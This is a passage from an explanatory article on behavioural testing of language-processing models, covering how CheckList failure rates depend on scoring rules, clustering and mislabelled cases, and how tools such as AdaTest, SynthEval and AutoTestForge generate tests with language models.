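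Pairs of tests are often more informative than single tests. When the answer was "yes" instead of "no", Microsoft's failure rate fell from 96.8% to 9.0%. A program that reacted to "fantastic" and ignored the last word would produce roughly this pattern. Google's service also failed 57.6% of the "yes" cases, so ignoring the last word can't fully explain its failures.

BERT and RoBERTa did better than the commercial services on almost every test that did not depend on the neutral label. This surprised the researchers, because the companies advertised their services for social media and kept improving them with customers' feedback, whereas the research models had learned sentiment from film reviews. But BERT, unlike the services, always labelled "I am a ..." sentences negative when the next word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

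The duplicate-question tests show how much a failure rate can depend on the wording of a template. Two sets of question pairs tested whether models could tell "before" from "after". RoBERTa failed 34.4% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", which are not duplicates, but none of the pairs that asked about someone's life before and after becoming an agent. BERT failed 98% of the first set and all of the second. A tester who had written only the second set would have concluded that RoBERTa had mastered the distinction.

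### How scoring choices change the rates

A failure rate also depends on the rules for what counts as a failure, such as CheckList's margin of 0.1 for changes in probability. Suppose a model gives a tweet a 0.51 probability of being positive, and 0.49 after a typing error is added. The label changes from positive to negative, but CheckList counts a pass because the probability has hardly changed. That is reasonable for someone studying the model, but too generous if a product shows users only the label, because they see it change from positive to negative. The rule for invariance tests can also hide a large change, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 passes because the label stays positive.

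The failure rate also depends on the number of changed versions in each case. If a case passes only when every version gets the same answer as the original, more versions mean more chances to fail. If each version had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, a case with one version would fail 5% of the time and a case with ten would fail about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Two teams can therefore compare their invariance results only if they made the same number of changed versions of each text.

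BERT and RoBERTa were trained on SST-2, which has no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as "neutral". The two models passed "The company is Australian" only if their probability was in that range, and classifiers trained on two labels are usually far more confident. Their failure rates of 94.6% and 81.8% therefore reflect their training data and are weak evidence of whether they understood the sentence. The same range makes other tests easier. "The food is not poor" may be positive or neutral, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.40 passes, although it rates "negative" as more likely. Luz de Araujo and Roth used the same range, which keeps their figures comparable but affects them in the same ways.

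Sometimes a team wants a pass or fail result instead of a failure rate. When Ribeiro and Lundberg used CheckList's suites to judge repairs, they counted a model as failing a topic if its failure rate was above 20%. By this standard, a RoBERTa model failed 22 of 53 duplicate-question topics and 11 of 39 sentiment topics before any repair. They report that other thresholds, such as 10%, did not affect the relative results. The threshold is a convention for counting topics and doesn't measure harm. A model with a 19% failure rate passes, while one with 21% gets the same fail as one with 100%. A team deciding whether to release a product would do better to set the limit for each test according to how much harm a mistake would do.

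### A 25% failure rate that hides a 100% one

In an invented example, a tester fills the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" with four forms of negation, five verbs ("love", "like", "enjoy", "admire" and "appreciate") and ten nouns, which gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 cases. The expected label for every case is "negative". The model fails 50 of them, so its failure rate is 25%.

The tester then counts the failures separately for each form:

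| Form of negation | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "didn't" | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| "don't" | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| "wouldn't say I" | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| "can't say I" | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All forms | 200 | 50 | 25% |

The model handles three forms of negation perfectly and always misreads the fourth, so its overall failure rate of 25% doesn't describe its performance on any single form. Breaking the results down by verb or noun would not have revealed this, because the failure rate is the same for every verb (10 of 40 cases) and every noun (5 of 20). The tester has to break the results down by every slot, since nobody knows in advance which one matters.

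The overall failure rate also depends on what the tester puts in the lists. If the tester had thought of nine harmless forms and the same bad one, the failure rate would have been 10%, and the model would have passed under Ribeiro and Lundberg's 20% threshold despite still having the fault. If the tester had thought of only the first three forms, the rate would have been zero.

### Why 200 cases may be worth five

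If a tester wants to know how the model handles negation in general, the usual margin of error will be wrong, because it assumes that the 200 cases are independent. They are not, since once the model has misread "I can't say I love the food", the tester can predict what it will do with "I can't say I love the service". For a failure rate *p* in *N* independent cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which here would be √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it would run from 19% to 31%.

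Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Their remedy is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation. With *n* cases in each group, or cluster, and a correlation *ρ* between the results of cases in the same cluster, the formulas are:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

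effective sample = *N* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

When *ρ* is 0, results for cases with the same form of negation are no more alike than any others, and the effective sample is all 200 cases. When *ρ* is 1, every case of a form has the same result, as in the invented example, and the effective sample is four. Real results are rarely that uniform, but even with a correlation of 0.8 and 50 cases per form, the effective sample is only 200/(1 + 49 × 0.8) = 200/40.2, or about 5, and the standard error grows from 3.1 points to about 19.

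Adding nouns would barely increase the effective sample. With 100 nouns instead of 10, the tester would have 2,000 cases, 500 for each form, and the effective sample would be 2,000/(1 + 499 × 0.8), which is still about 5. With 40 forms of negation and five cases for each, the tester would have only 200 cases, but the effective sample would be 200/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 48. A tester would therefore learn more about negation by finding more ways to negate a sentence than by adding nouns. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the forms as a random draw from all the forms in English, when they are the ones the tester happened to think of.

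The correction depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester cares only about these four forms with these verbs and nouns, the 200 cases are the whole population, and 25% is exact. *GYROval* cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for a similar point, that the need to cluster comes from how researchers drew the sample and not from correlation alone.

Public benchmarks have clusters too, and their effect is often large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that measures the correlation from the results themselves:

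SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s*_{i,c} − *s̄*)(*s*_{j,c} − *s̄*) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*_{i,c} is the score on case *i* of cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of cases in the same cluster. If two such cases tend to score above or below average together, the product of their deviations from the average tends to be positive, and the error grows. For the invented example, the formula gives about 22 points, seven times the ordinary standard error.

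Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated clustered errors for the company's models. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and the clustered error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The ratio implies that the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, clustering nearly doubled the error, from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the error rose by a tenth. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Testers could do the same with templates, writing "200 cases, 4 forms of negation" instead of "200 cases" to warn readers that the cases are not all independent.

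Most templates have too few clusters for even the clustered formula to be reliable. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, below which the formula tends to underestimate the error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. On small clustered data, intervals from both the ordinary and the clustered formula contained it less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian method that gave each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, produced intervals that contained it often enough. The comparison favoured this method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. However, when the researchers also tried assumptions that did not match the data, their Bayesian intervals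 generally did no worse than the ordinary ones.

When a model fails none of 50 test cases, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester could be certain that the model never fails. For independent cases, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which here gives a range of 0% to about 7% for the failure rate.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling. It draws whole clusters rather than single cases from the results, at random and with repetition allowed, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times. In the invented example, about a third of the resamples would miss "can't say I" and give a failure rate of 0%, while others would include it two or three times. The wide spread fairly reflects how little one can learn from four forms, although Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also tends to give intervals that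 are too narrow when data are scarce.

Miller recommends comparing two models on the same cases by calculating the difference case by case, because the same cases tend to be hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, with or without clusters.

In the example, the model fails all fifty "can't say I" cases, which is enough to reveal the fault and justify repairing the model without any of this arithmetic. The arithmetic matters when someone wants to use the suite's results to make a claim about negation, or to say that one model handles negation better than another.

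### When the suite is wrong

A failed case means that the model's answer differs from the suite's, and sometimes the model's answer is correct. CheckList's duplicate-question suite includes pairs like "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" These questions have different meanings, so the correct label is "not duplicate". Luz de Araujo and Roth found the released cases labelled "duplicate", assumed this was an accident, and corrected the labels before using the suite.

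When there are only two labels, reversing them turns a failure rate of *x*% into one of 100 − *x*%, and a perfect model fails every case. Ribeiro and colleagues published failure rates of 71.4% for BERT and 100% for RoBERTa on this test. RoBERTa's results on three related tests suggest that the published figures came from the reversed labels:

| Pair of questions | Duplicates? | Order of the names | RoBERTa's failure rate |
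|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Yes | Different | 100.0% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Yes | Different | 98.6% |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | No | Same | 100.0% |

A model that called two questions duplicates whenever the names came in the same order would fail all three tests in this way. It would also correctly call the questions about Rachel and Christian "not duplicate", because their names are in a different order. RoBERTa's true failure rate on that test was therefore probably close to zero, though it seems to have relied on a shortcut. The published failure rate of 100% should not be used as evidence.

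A wrong label can also be a misprint that doesn't affect the results. In the published table of sentiment tests, "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." has the label "negative". The error is probably only in the table, because RoBERTa failed only 3.0% of that test, which would be nearly impossible if the suite itself mislabelled the positive sentences.

Other errors affect only some combinations of words. Suppose a tester adds "miss" to the list of positive verbs, thinking of "I miss the food". The template then produces "I didn't miss the flight" with the label "negative", although the sentence is good news. Perturbations can cause similar errors. One of CheckList's tests keeps the first word and the names of a question, has RoBERTa fill in the rest, and labels the result as not a duplicate of the original. That label should be right for most questions, but RoBERTa may occasionally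 write a paraphrase, and a model that recognises it will fail the case. BERT and RoBERTa failed about 30% of the cases in that test, but the rate alone doesn't show how many of those failures came from wrong labels.

A test's author should read a random sample of its cases, including both passes and failures, before trusting it. A quick look is enough to catch a labelling error that affects every case. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 20 cases has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong label, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance.

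Reading a random sample of the generated sentences can miss a bad pairing like "miss" and "flight", which would appear in only one sentence in dozens. The test author should therefore try each new word with every word in the other lists and check whether the label is still correct. A word that works with only some of the others needs its own template.

A second person should then label a sample without seeing the expected answers, because the test author knows what each sentence is supposed to test and tends to read it that way. If the second person disagrees with the expected answer in one case in ten, a failure rate of 8% may be entirely due to bad labels. The author should rewrite or drop the disputed cases. CheckList can score predictions saved in a file, so after correcting labels the author can recalculate the failure rates without running the model again.

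## Generating tests with a language model

A template produces hundreds of sentences, but a person still has to think of the pattern, so a fault that appears only in an unusual phrasing stays hidden until somebody tries that phrasing. Since about 2022, researchers have used a second language model, the generator model, to write tests for the target model. Their methods differ mainly in how much work they leave to people. They range from having a person approve every test to having programs write the sentences, supply the expected answers and discard tests that look bad. The proportion of wrong tests matters more when people read fewer of them.

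### AdaTest's Testing Loop

AdaTest, by Ribeiro and Lundberg, leaves the most to the person. It has a Testing Loop for finding failures and a Debugging Loop for training the target model on them. It keeps tests in a tree of topics, where "Sensitive" can contain "Racial" and "Immigration". Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that "I am a racial minority" should not be labelled negative. Each test's failure score, such as the probability that the target model gives to the wrong label, shows how close a passing test is to failing.

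One round of the loop has four steps:

1. AdaTest picks about seven tests from a topic and puts them in a prompt for the generator, which was GPT-3 in the experiments. It favours tests with high failure scores, adds some variety, and tends to place the highest scores last, where they influence the output most.
2. The generator continues the list many times over, which gives 25 to 150 proposals.
3. The target model runs on all the proposals, and AdaTest sorts them by failure score.
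4. The person reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and files them in the tree.

The accepted tests go into the next prompt. Because they have high failure scores, the generator's next proposals tend to resemble sentences that the target model handles poorly. If a topic has no tests yet, AdaTest fills the prompt with tests from neighbouring topics and labels each with its place in the topic tree, so the new topic's name is the only information the generator has about that topic.

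In one session, a user started with a sentence that a sentiment model classified correctly and ended with one that it got badly wrong. The first test was "This is not good", for which the model's confidence in "positive" was 0. Later tests were criticisms of particular foods, and the confidence rose to 0.28 for a pizza and 0.6 for Thai escargot. It reached 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which is also negative.

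Few people would have thought to try the sentence about eggs. The user found it because each accepted test moved the next suggestions a little closer to a failure.

A person reviews the language model's proposals to catch bad tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg started the "Sensitive" topic with CheckList tests that Microsoft's sentiment service passed. GPT-3 soon proposed "I am a racial minority" and also "I am tired of being silenced", both with the expected answer "not negative". The service labelled both sentences negative, which was wrong for the first but right for the second, where the expected answer was wrong. Sorting by failure score moves bad tests to the top of the list along with real failures, because a good model fails nearly every test that has the wrong expected answer.

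A finished tree can be a starting point for testing other models. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the same tree on Google's service, they immediately found failures in most topics. They found none in the immigration topic at first, but after one round of new suggestions they found that the service labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

### Whether the loop finds more failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. The participants used both tools, in random order, to test Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an early text generator used for auto-complete. For each task, they got a topic with four passing tests and had eight minutes to find as many failures as they could. Both tools showed the target model's scores as the participants typed.

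Not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, the participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was one test.

Many of the failures depended on small differences in wording. The sentiment service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. It correctly labelled "I will not be coming back" negative, but adding "I am sure I can find a better place" changed the label to positive. CheckList's original suite had covered the same topics, and the service had failed only 4% of the cases in a test that included clearly positive sentences and none in a test of negated praise. Those low failure rates did not carry over to phrasings outside the suite's templates.

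The fivefold gain is in the number of failures found, which may be larger than the number of separate faults. AdaTest steers towards sentences that resemble earlier failures, so ten failures in a topic may have one cause, like the fifty "can't say I" sentences in the invented example. Removing near-duplicates only partly corrects this. The share of failing tests in an AdaTest topic is also not a failure rate, because the tool selected those tests for their high scores. To measure how common a fault is, a tester has to write new sentences of that kind and count both passes and failures.

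The second study involved 24 people in the United States with no background in programming, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for political statements that they would feel comfortable posting but that Perspective, the moderation service, would rate as toxic. For each topic they spent five minutes with an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people type examples to try to fool a model, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

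Because participants always used AdaTest second, some of the gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a 2.5-fold gain, based on how much participants improved between their first and second topics with the simpler tool. Allowing for that, AdaTest would still have about a fourfold advantage.

Each participant also wrote statements on behalf of the opposing political side. Six other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements attributed to their own side. They approved statements by real members of their side about twice as often as statements by people from the opposing side. A generator can write fluent sentences about any group, but the participants chose which ones to keep, and they chose less well for a group they did not belong to. A team that tests for harm to a group therefore needs testers from that group,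 much as HateCheck's creators needed their interviews.

The case studies were less controlled but had similar results. One bilingual speaker with no technical training looked for gender errors in a commercial translation system and found 32 with AdaTest, compared with 4 in the Dynabench-style interface. At a large software company, a team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. According to Microsoft, the team had spent three months on development, including CheckList tests and extra training data from GPT-3. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found many new failures. One came from a pattern they had never thought to test, as in "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They had also tested whether the model gave the same answer when one name replaced another, but not when "I" replaced the name.

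### More cases, or more things to test

*TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) requires less human work. A developer annotates a few templates, GPT-3 writes most of the test cases, and a classifier filters out invalid ones. The resulting suites, which covered sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and inference between sentences, were more varied than hand-written ones and exposed more errors.

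Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent labels in the suite when they reused it for *AutoTestForge*, although Yang, Haque and their co-authors had written that the filter guaranteed correct suites. The method also depends on templates that someone has already written. It adds variety within a cell of the grid but, as Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) point out in *SYNTHEVAL*, it does not discover new patterns.

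Weaver, by contrast, helps testers decide what to test. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Weaver uses a language model to build a knowledge base of concepts related to the task, then recommends some for the tester to accept or explore further. In a user study, both experts and non-experts identified more concepts worth testing, and more varied ones, when they used the tool. Together they found over 200 failing cases for ChatGPT on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. Help with choosing what to test had also mattered in CheckList's experiment, more than templates did.

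### SynthEval: looking where two models disagree

Zhao and colleagues wanted people to start from a list of likely failures instead of reviewing suggestions round by round. Their method, SynthEval, begins by generating a large set of unlabelled sentences. The researchers used Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, to generate 100,000 of them. To vary the output, they gave the model five words from a real film review each time and had it continue the text.

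Two models then classified every sentence. One was the target model. The other, the reference model, was Llama 2 again, this time with four labelled examples in its prompt. For each sentence *x*, the researchers calculated the disagreement

*d*(*x*) = | *p*_target(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*_reference(*ŷ* | *x*) |

where *ŷ* is the label the target model considers most likely. They kept the 10,000 sentences with the largest *d*.

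People then looked for phrases that occurred often in the 10,000 sentences, read examples, guessed why the target model had gone wrong, and wrote a simple template to test each guess. The templates matter because they replace the reference model's predictions with labels chosen by a person. The researchers ended up with 12 patterns for sentiment analysis and 8 for toxic language detection.

One of the systems tested was a large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets. It correctly classified 92.4% of the SST-2 validation sentences but only 10.17% of positive sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong."

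In the opposite reversal, where the first sentence had a positive adjective and "I was wrong" made the whole text negative, the model's accuracy was 57.29%. The two results suggest that the model mostly weighed up the words and ignored how the second sentence reverses the first, since "awful" and "wrong" are both negative, while "nice" is positive and "wrong" is negative. DistilBERT, a smaller model, scored similarly on the two reversals, with 2.78% and 44.84%.

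CheckList had already tested a reversal within one sentence (the plane that wasn't awful), and its RoBERTa model failed only 7.2% of those cases. The two RoBERTa models had different training, so the comparison is loose, but a tester who used only that template could easily have concluded that RoBERTa could handle reversals.

Some templates exposed a weakness in only one of the two target models. DistilBERT misclassified every case of "I was blown away by this book", while RoBERTa got 98.8% right. Both models failed every case that called something "a perfect little atrocity". The search also found ironic sentences that DistilBERT classified by their literal meaning, but the researchers could not write a template for irony because it depends on context. SynthEval therefore measures only weaknesses that fit a template.

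A more serious problem is that ranking by disagreement misses mistakes that both models make. Suppose a sentence is negative, but the target model gives "positive" a probability of 0.97 and the reference model gives it 0.95. Both are wrong, but *d* is only 0.02, so the sentence lands near the bottom of the list and nobody reads it.

The published accuracies show how many of the target model's errors this could hide. On SST-2, the target model was wrong on 7.6% of sentences and the reference model on 7.0%. The reference would share 92% (7.0/7.6) of the target's errors if the two sets overlapped as much as possible, and 7% if they were unrelated. The true overlap is unknown, but it is probably well above 7%, because sentences that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

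The reference model needs to make different mistakes from the target, but it doesn't have to be better, so a model trained on different data is a better choice than a closely related one. Sentences that the reference gets wrong and the target gets right also rise to the top of the list, but they only add reading time, because people decide on the labels later.

### Expected answers for translation

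A method that doesn't use hand-written labels needs another source of expected answers. This is difficult for translation because most sentences have many correct translations. Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023) address this in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* by checking a single detail in each sentence.

To test units of measurement, for example, they asked ChatGPT for English sentences that each contained exactly one unit. They removed duplicates and sentences that broke the rules, and continued until they had 1,000. Then they asked ChatGPT for every acceptable translation of each unit. For "miles" in German, this candidate set might be "Meilen" and "mi". A translation passes if it contains any member of the set, even if there are errors elsewhere in the sentence. "Ich lief 3 Meilen" therefore passes, and "Ich lief 3 km" fails.

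The tests revealed differences that did not show in overall quality scores. A commercial system scored best overall but did poorly on whole numbers in Spanish, because it used a comma to separate thousands, as in "12,577". Some Spanish-speaking countries accept this, so whether it is a fault depends on where the customers live. Two open models, each built for a single language pair, sometimes translated parts of web addresses. One turned "www.scientificjournal.org" into "www.cientificojournal.org", a small change that breaks the link.

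ChatGPT's sentences varied more than its details. The 1,000 sentences about currencies contained only about 52 different currencies. Ferrando and colleagues therefore calculated a pass rate for each value first and then averaged over the values:

macro pass rate = (1/|*V*|) Σ_v (1/*N*_v) Σ_i *c*_i

Here *V* is the set of distinct values, such as currencies, *N*_v is the number of sentences with value *v*, and *c*_i is 1 if sentence *i* passes and 0 if it fails. This keeps a few common currencies from dominating the result, but 1,000 sentences that share 52 currencies are still not 1,000 independent cases.

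The researchers checked the method by reading 100 passes and 100 failures for each kind of detail. The candidate sets for units, currencies and large numbers left out some correct translations, so good translations failed. After people added the missing entries, a new sample contained hardly any mistakes. The corrections raised every model's pass rate by a similar amount, which suggests even the uncorrected tests would have ranked the models reasonably well.

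Idioms were much harder to check because nobody can list all the ways to translate them. For each idiom, ChatGPT supplied one good translation and one that was too literal, such as "muy emocionado" (very excited) and "sobre la luna" for "over the moon" in Spanish. A program then used a language model's numerical representations to judge which of the two was closer to some part of the translation being tested. In the English–German sample, 59 of the 100 passes and 16 of the 100 failures were wrong.

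These error rates make the measured pass rate almost useless as an estimate of the true one. If a system passed 40% of the idiom tests, its true pass rate would be about 0.40 × 0.41 + 0.60 × 0.16, or 26%. If it passed 80%, the true rate would be about 36%, only ten percentage points higher.

### Expected answers from real text and databases

A generator can also start from text with a known label. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) used Amazon reviews, whose star ratings show whether the customer was satisfied. A program grouped the reviews by meaning into five clusters, which closely matched the product categories, and picked ten varied reviews from each cluster. Llama 2 then wrote about four one-sentence tests from each review, about 200 in all.

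A test can't always take the label of its source review, because some reviews are mixed. "The toy has good quality, but the price is too high" counts as negative, but a test drawn from it might be "The quality of the toy is pretty good!", which is positive. Li and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 label each test again and then checked the labels by hand. They found only ten mistakes, mostly in sentences with mixed feelings. Removing those cases made the labels more accurate, but it also took out some of the sentences most likely to confuse a classifier.

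BERT scored between 93.9% and 98.0% on tests generated from the held-out reviews, about the same as its 95.8% on the reviews themselves. LightGBM, an older kind of classifier based on decision trees, fell from 91.7% to between 78% and 82%. The gap between the two models was much wider on these short, simple sentences than on the reviews.

The researchers generated each set three times with different random seeds. A logistic regression classifier scored 82.2%, 89.7% and 92.7% on three sets of nearly 200 cases from the same procedure, so a team that generated only one set could have been off by several points in either direction. The clusters also correspond to subjects, such as books or toys, rather than capabilities, so a developer can't tell from a poor result whether negation or vocabulary caused it.

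A database can supply the expected answers to factual questions. In *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models*, Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay built their tests from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. They compared each model's answers with the graph and with the same model's answers to equivalent questions. About 19% of the inputs exposed an error in at least one of four models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The expected answers do not depend on a generator's judgement. However, the method works only for facts that someone has recorded, and any errors in the graph carry over into the tests.

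### AutoTestForge: labels by vote

AutoTestForge, the system by Xing and colleagues, leaves the least to people. A large model (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 70B) describes a sentence structure and writes a template for it, with word lists and a label. CheckList's software fills the template, and RoBERTa replaces some of the words to add variety. Five small classifiers then vote on each case:

- If all five agree with the label, the program drops the case as too easy.
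- If three or four agree, it keeps the case.
- If two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites the case.

Next, the program makes more versions of the tests with synonyms, mentions of social groups, typing errors and changes designed to fool a classifier. It then drops the easy cases again. Four small sentiment classifiers failed an average of 30.9% of the final tests, compared with 16.0% for CheckList and 17.8% for TestAug.

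Dropping easy cases raises the failure rate by itself, so these figures do not show that AutoTestForge is better at finding faults. Suppose one of the five voters is also the model being tested. It fails 50 of 1,000 cases, and all five voters get 600 of the cases right. None of the model's failures can be among those 600, so dropping those 600 cases leaves 50 failures in 400 and raises the failure rate from 5% to 12.5%. For each task, two of the five voters were also among the four target models.

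Voting can also count a correct label as a mistake if most of the classifiers share a fault. For example, BERT and the three commercial services of 2019 misclassified most sentences like the one about the plane. A vote among those four would have sent these correctly labelled cases for rewriting. Voting is most reliable where the models already do well, but testers have the least need for new tests there.

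The results for larger models raise another doubt, because some of the recorded failures may come from faulty test cases. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, failed 2.2% of the sentiment cases from hand-written templates and 37.4% after AutoTestForge expanded the same templates. Some of these may be real failures caused by typing errors or attacks, but a synonym can also change the meaning. Xing and colleagues give the example of "delicious food" becoming "acceptable food", and they used RoBERTa to filter out such replacements. An automatic classifier of text quality rated 0.7% of the cases from fully machine-written templates as low quality before the expansion and 31.9% afterwards. The classifier did not check labels, so its ratings cannot show how many of GPT-4o's failures were genuine.

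### How often generated tests are wrong

A generated test can be invalid because its label is wrong, because it reads too unnaturally for any user to have written it, or because it belongs in another category. Llama 2, for example, sometimes added random characters to the end of its sentences, which gave Zhao and colleagues the idea of a test with 60 to 70 such characters. Two detectors of toxic language got less than 6% of these cases right, but their accuracy was 83.7% and 100% with only ten random characters. The failure on the longer strings is real, but it matters mainly if users might add them on purpose to get past the detector.

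Tests in the wrong category are harder to notice. AdaTest's users found that the sentiment service labelled "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive. The label is wrong, but the cause may be the idiom "can't wait", which usually expresses enthusiasm. A developer who filed the test under negation and added more sentences with "not" to the training data might not fix the mistake.

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often tests are invalid. They studied four programs that change words in labelled text and assume the label still applies. One of the programs used CheckList's perturbations. The programs produced 8,000 cases for BERT models on five datasets, and the models failed 3,262. Three native English speakers assessed each of 500 randomly sampled failures.

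In 44% of the sampled failures, the label people gave differed from the expected label, so these were false alarms. The changes to the text had altered its meaning in 71% of the sample and made it unnatural in 57%. Only 15% kept the meaning and read naturally. In one case, a program had changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork", but the expected label was still negative.

The 44% is the share of wrong labels among reported failures. The share among all 8,000 cases was probably lower, because a good model tends to pass valid tests and fail invalid ones. But a developer mostly reads failures, so 44% is a fair measure of how much of that reading would have been wasted. These programs swapped words without taking much account of context, so the figure shouldn't be applied to sentences that a large language model writes from scratch.

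Huang and colleagues then built AEON, a filter that gives each changed text two scores. The first measures whether the meaning has stayed the same. A language model turns the words into vectors, and AEON compares the original with the changed text, both as a whole and in a small window around each change:

similarity = 0.1 × (lowest window score) + 0.2 × (average window score) + 0.7 × (whole-text score)

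The windows matter because a single changed word barely affects the average over a long text. They also provide context. "Charged" and "indicted" are near-synonyms in a courtroom, but not in a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged".

The second score measures naturalness. AEON hides each word in turn and uses BERT to estimate how probable that word is in its place. It then combines the lowest and the average probability, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so one very odd word can give the whole sentence a low score.

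Filtering with AEON reduced the share of false alarms among reported failures from 44% to 26.2%. False alarms remain partly because language models give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, including opposites. BERT's vectors for "reject" and "accept", for example, have a similarity of 0.846, where 1 means the same direction.

### What wrong labels do to a good model's score

The effect of wrong labels on a failure rate is easy to calculate for a task with two labels. Let *e* be the model's true error rate and *w* the share of cases with a wrong label. The model fails a correctly labelled case when it is wrong, and a wrongly labelled case when it is right. If its errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, the measured failure rate is

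*m* = *e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 cases, 10% of them with the wrong label, and the target model has a true error rate of 2%:

| | Cases | Failures | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Wrong label | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 116 | 884 |

The measured failure rate is 11.6%, almost six times the true rate, and 98 of the 116 failures (84%) are false alarms. For a poor model with a true error rate of 30%, the same tests would give a failure rate of 34%, and only about a fifth of the failures would be false alarms. Wrong labels therefore distort the results of good models most.

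They also make progress harder to detect. If the developer halved the good model's true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 11.6% to 10.8%. With 1,000 cases, each measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the developer could easily miss the improvement.

Someone who knows *w* can solve the formula for the true error rate:

*e* = (*m* − *w*) / (1 − 2*w*)

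With *m* = 11.6% and *w* = 10%, this gives 1.6%/0.8, or 2%. But the tester has to estimate *w* from a sample. If 10 of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for *w* runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. The model's true error rate would be about 7% at the lower end, and the formula gives a negative number at the upper end. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to show that the suite has a problem, but too small to correct the score of a good model.

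Checking the failures by hand works better. In the example, a person who checked all 116 would find the 18 real ones and miss only the two where a wrong label happened to match a wrong answer. This takes about an eighth of the effort of checking all 1,000 labels.

Generating tests with a language model works less well when the generator and the target model make the same mistakes. If one model writes both the sentence and the expected answer, and the target is the same model or a close relative, the wrong label may match the target's wrong answer. The case then passes, the measured failure rate is too low, and reading the failures won't reveal the problem. A person also has to read a sample of the passing cases to catch these errors.

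The generators in these studies date from 2020 to 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling mistakes on simple sentences. But target models have improved too, and the share of false alarms depends on how *w* compares with *e*. If 1% of labels are wrong and the target model errs on 0.5% of cases, two thirds of the reported failures will be false alarms.

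## Testing general-purpose chat models and agents

Most of the target models described so far returned a label or a short phrase, which a program could compare with the expected answer. A chat model writes free text, and two correct replies may not share a single sentence. An agent, a language model with access to tools such as a mailbox or a code editor, may take dozens of steps on a task and go wrong at any of them. Both can also give different results when a tester repeats the same case, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

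The rows of a grid for a general-purpose chat model or agent are behaviours, which might include following instructions, refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar, and correcting users instead of flattering them. The inputs are conversations, or tasks with files and tools.

### How the three test types carry over

Testers can't list every correct reply, so an MFT checks for a property that the reply must have. A model can phrase a fifty-word summary in many ways, but the summary has to be accurate and short enough. An INV rewords the request, and the substance of the reply should stay the same even if its wording changes. In a DIR, the tester changes a fact that should change the advice. For example, if the model suggests a noodle recipe with peanut sauce and the tester adds to the request that a guest is allergic to peanuts, the new recipe should leave out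 the sauce.

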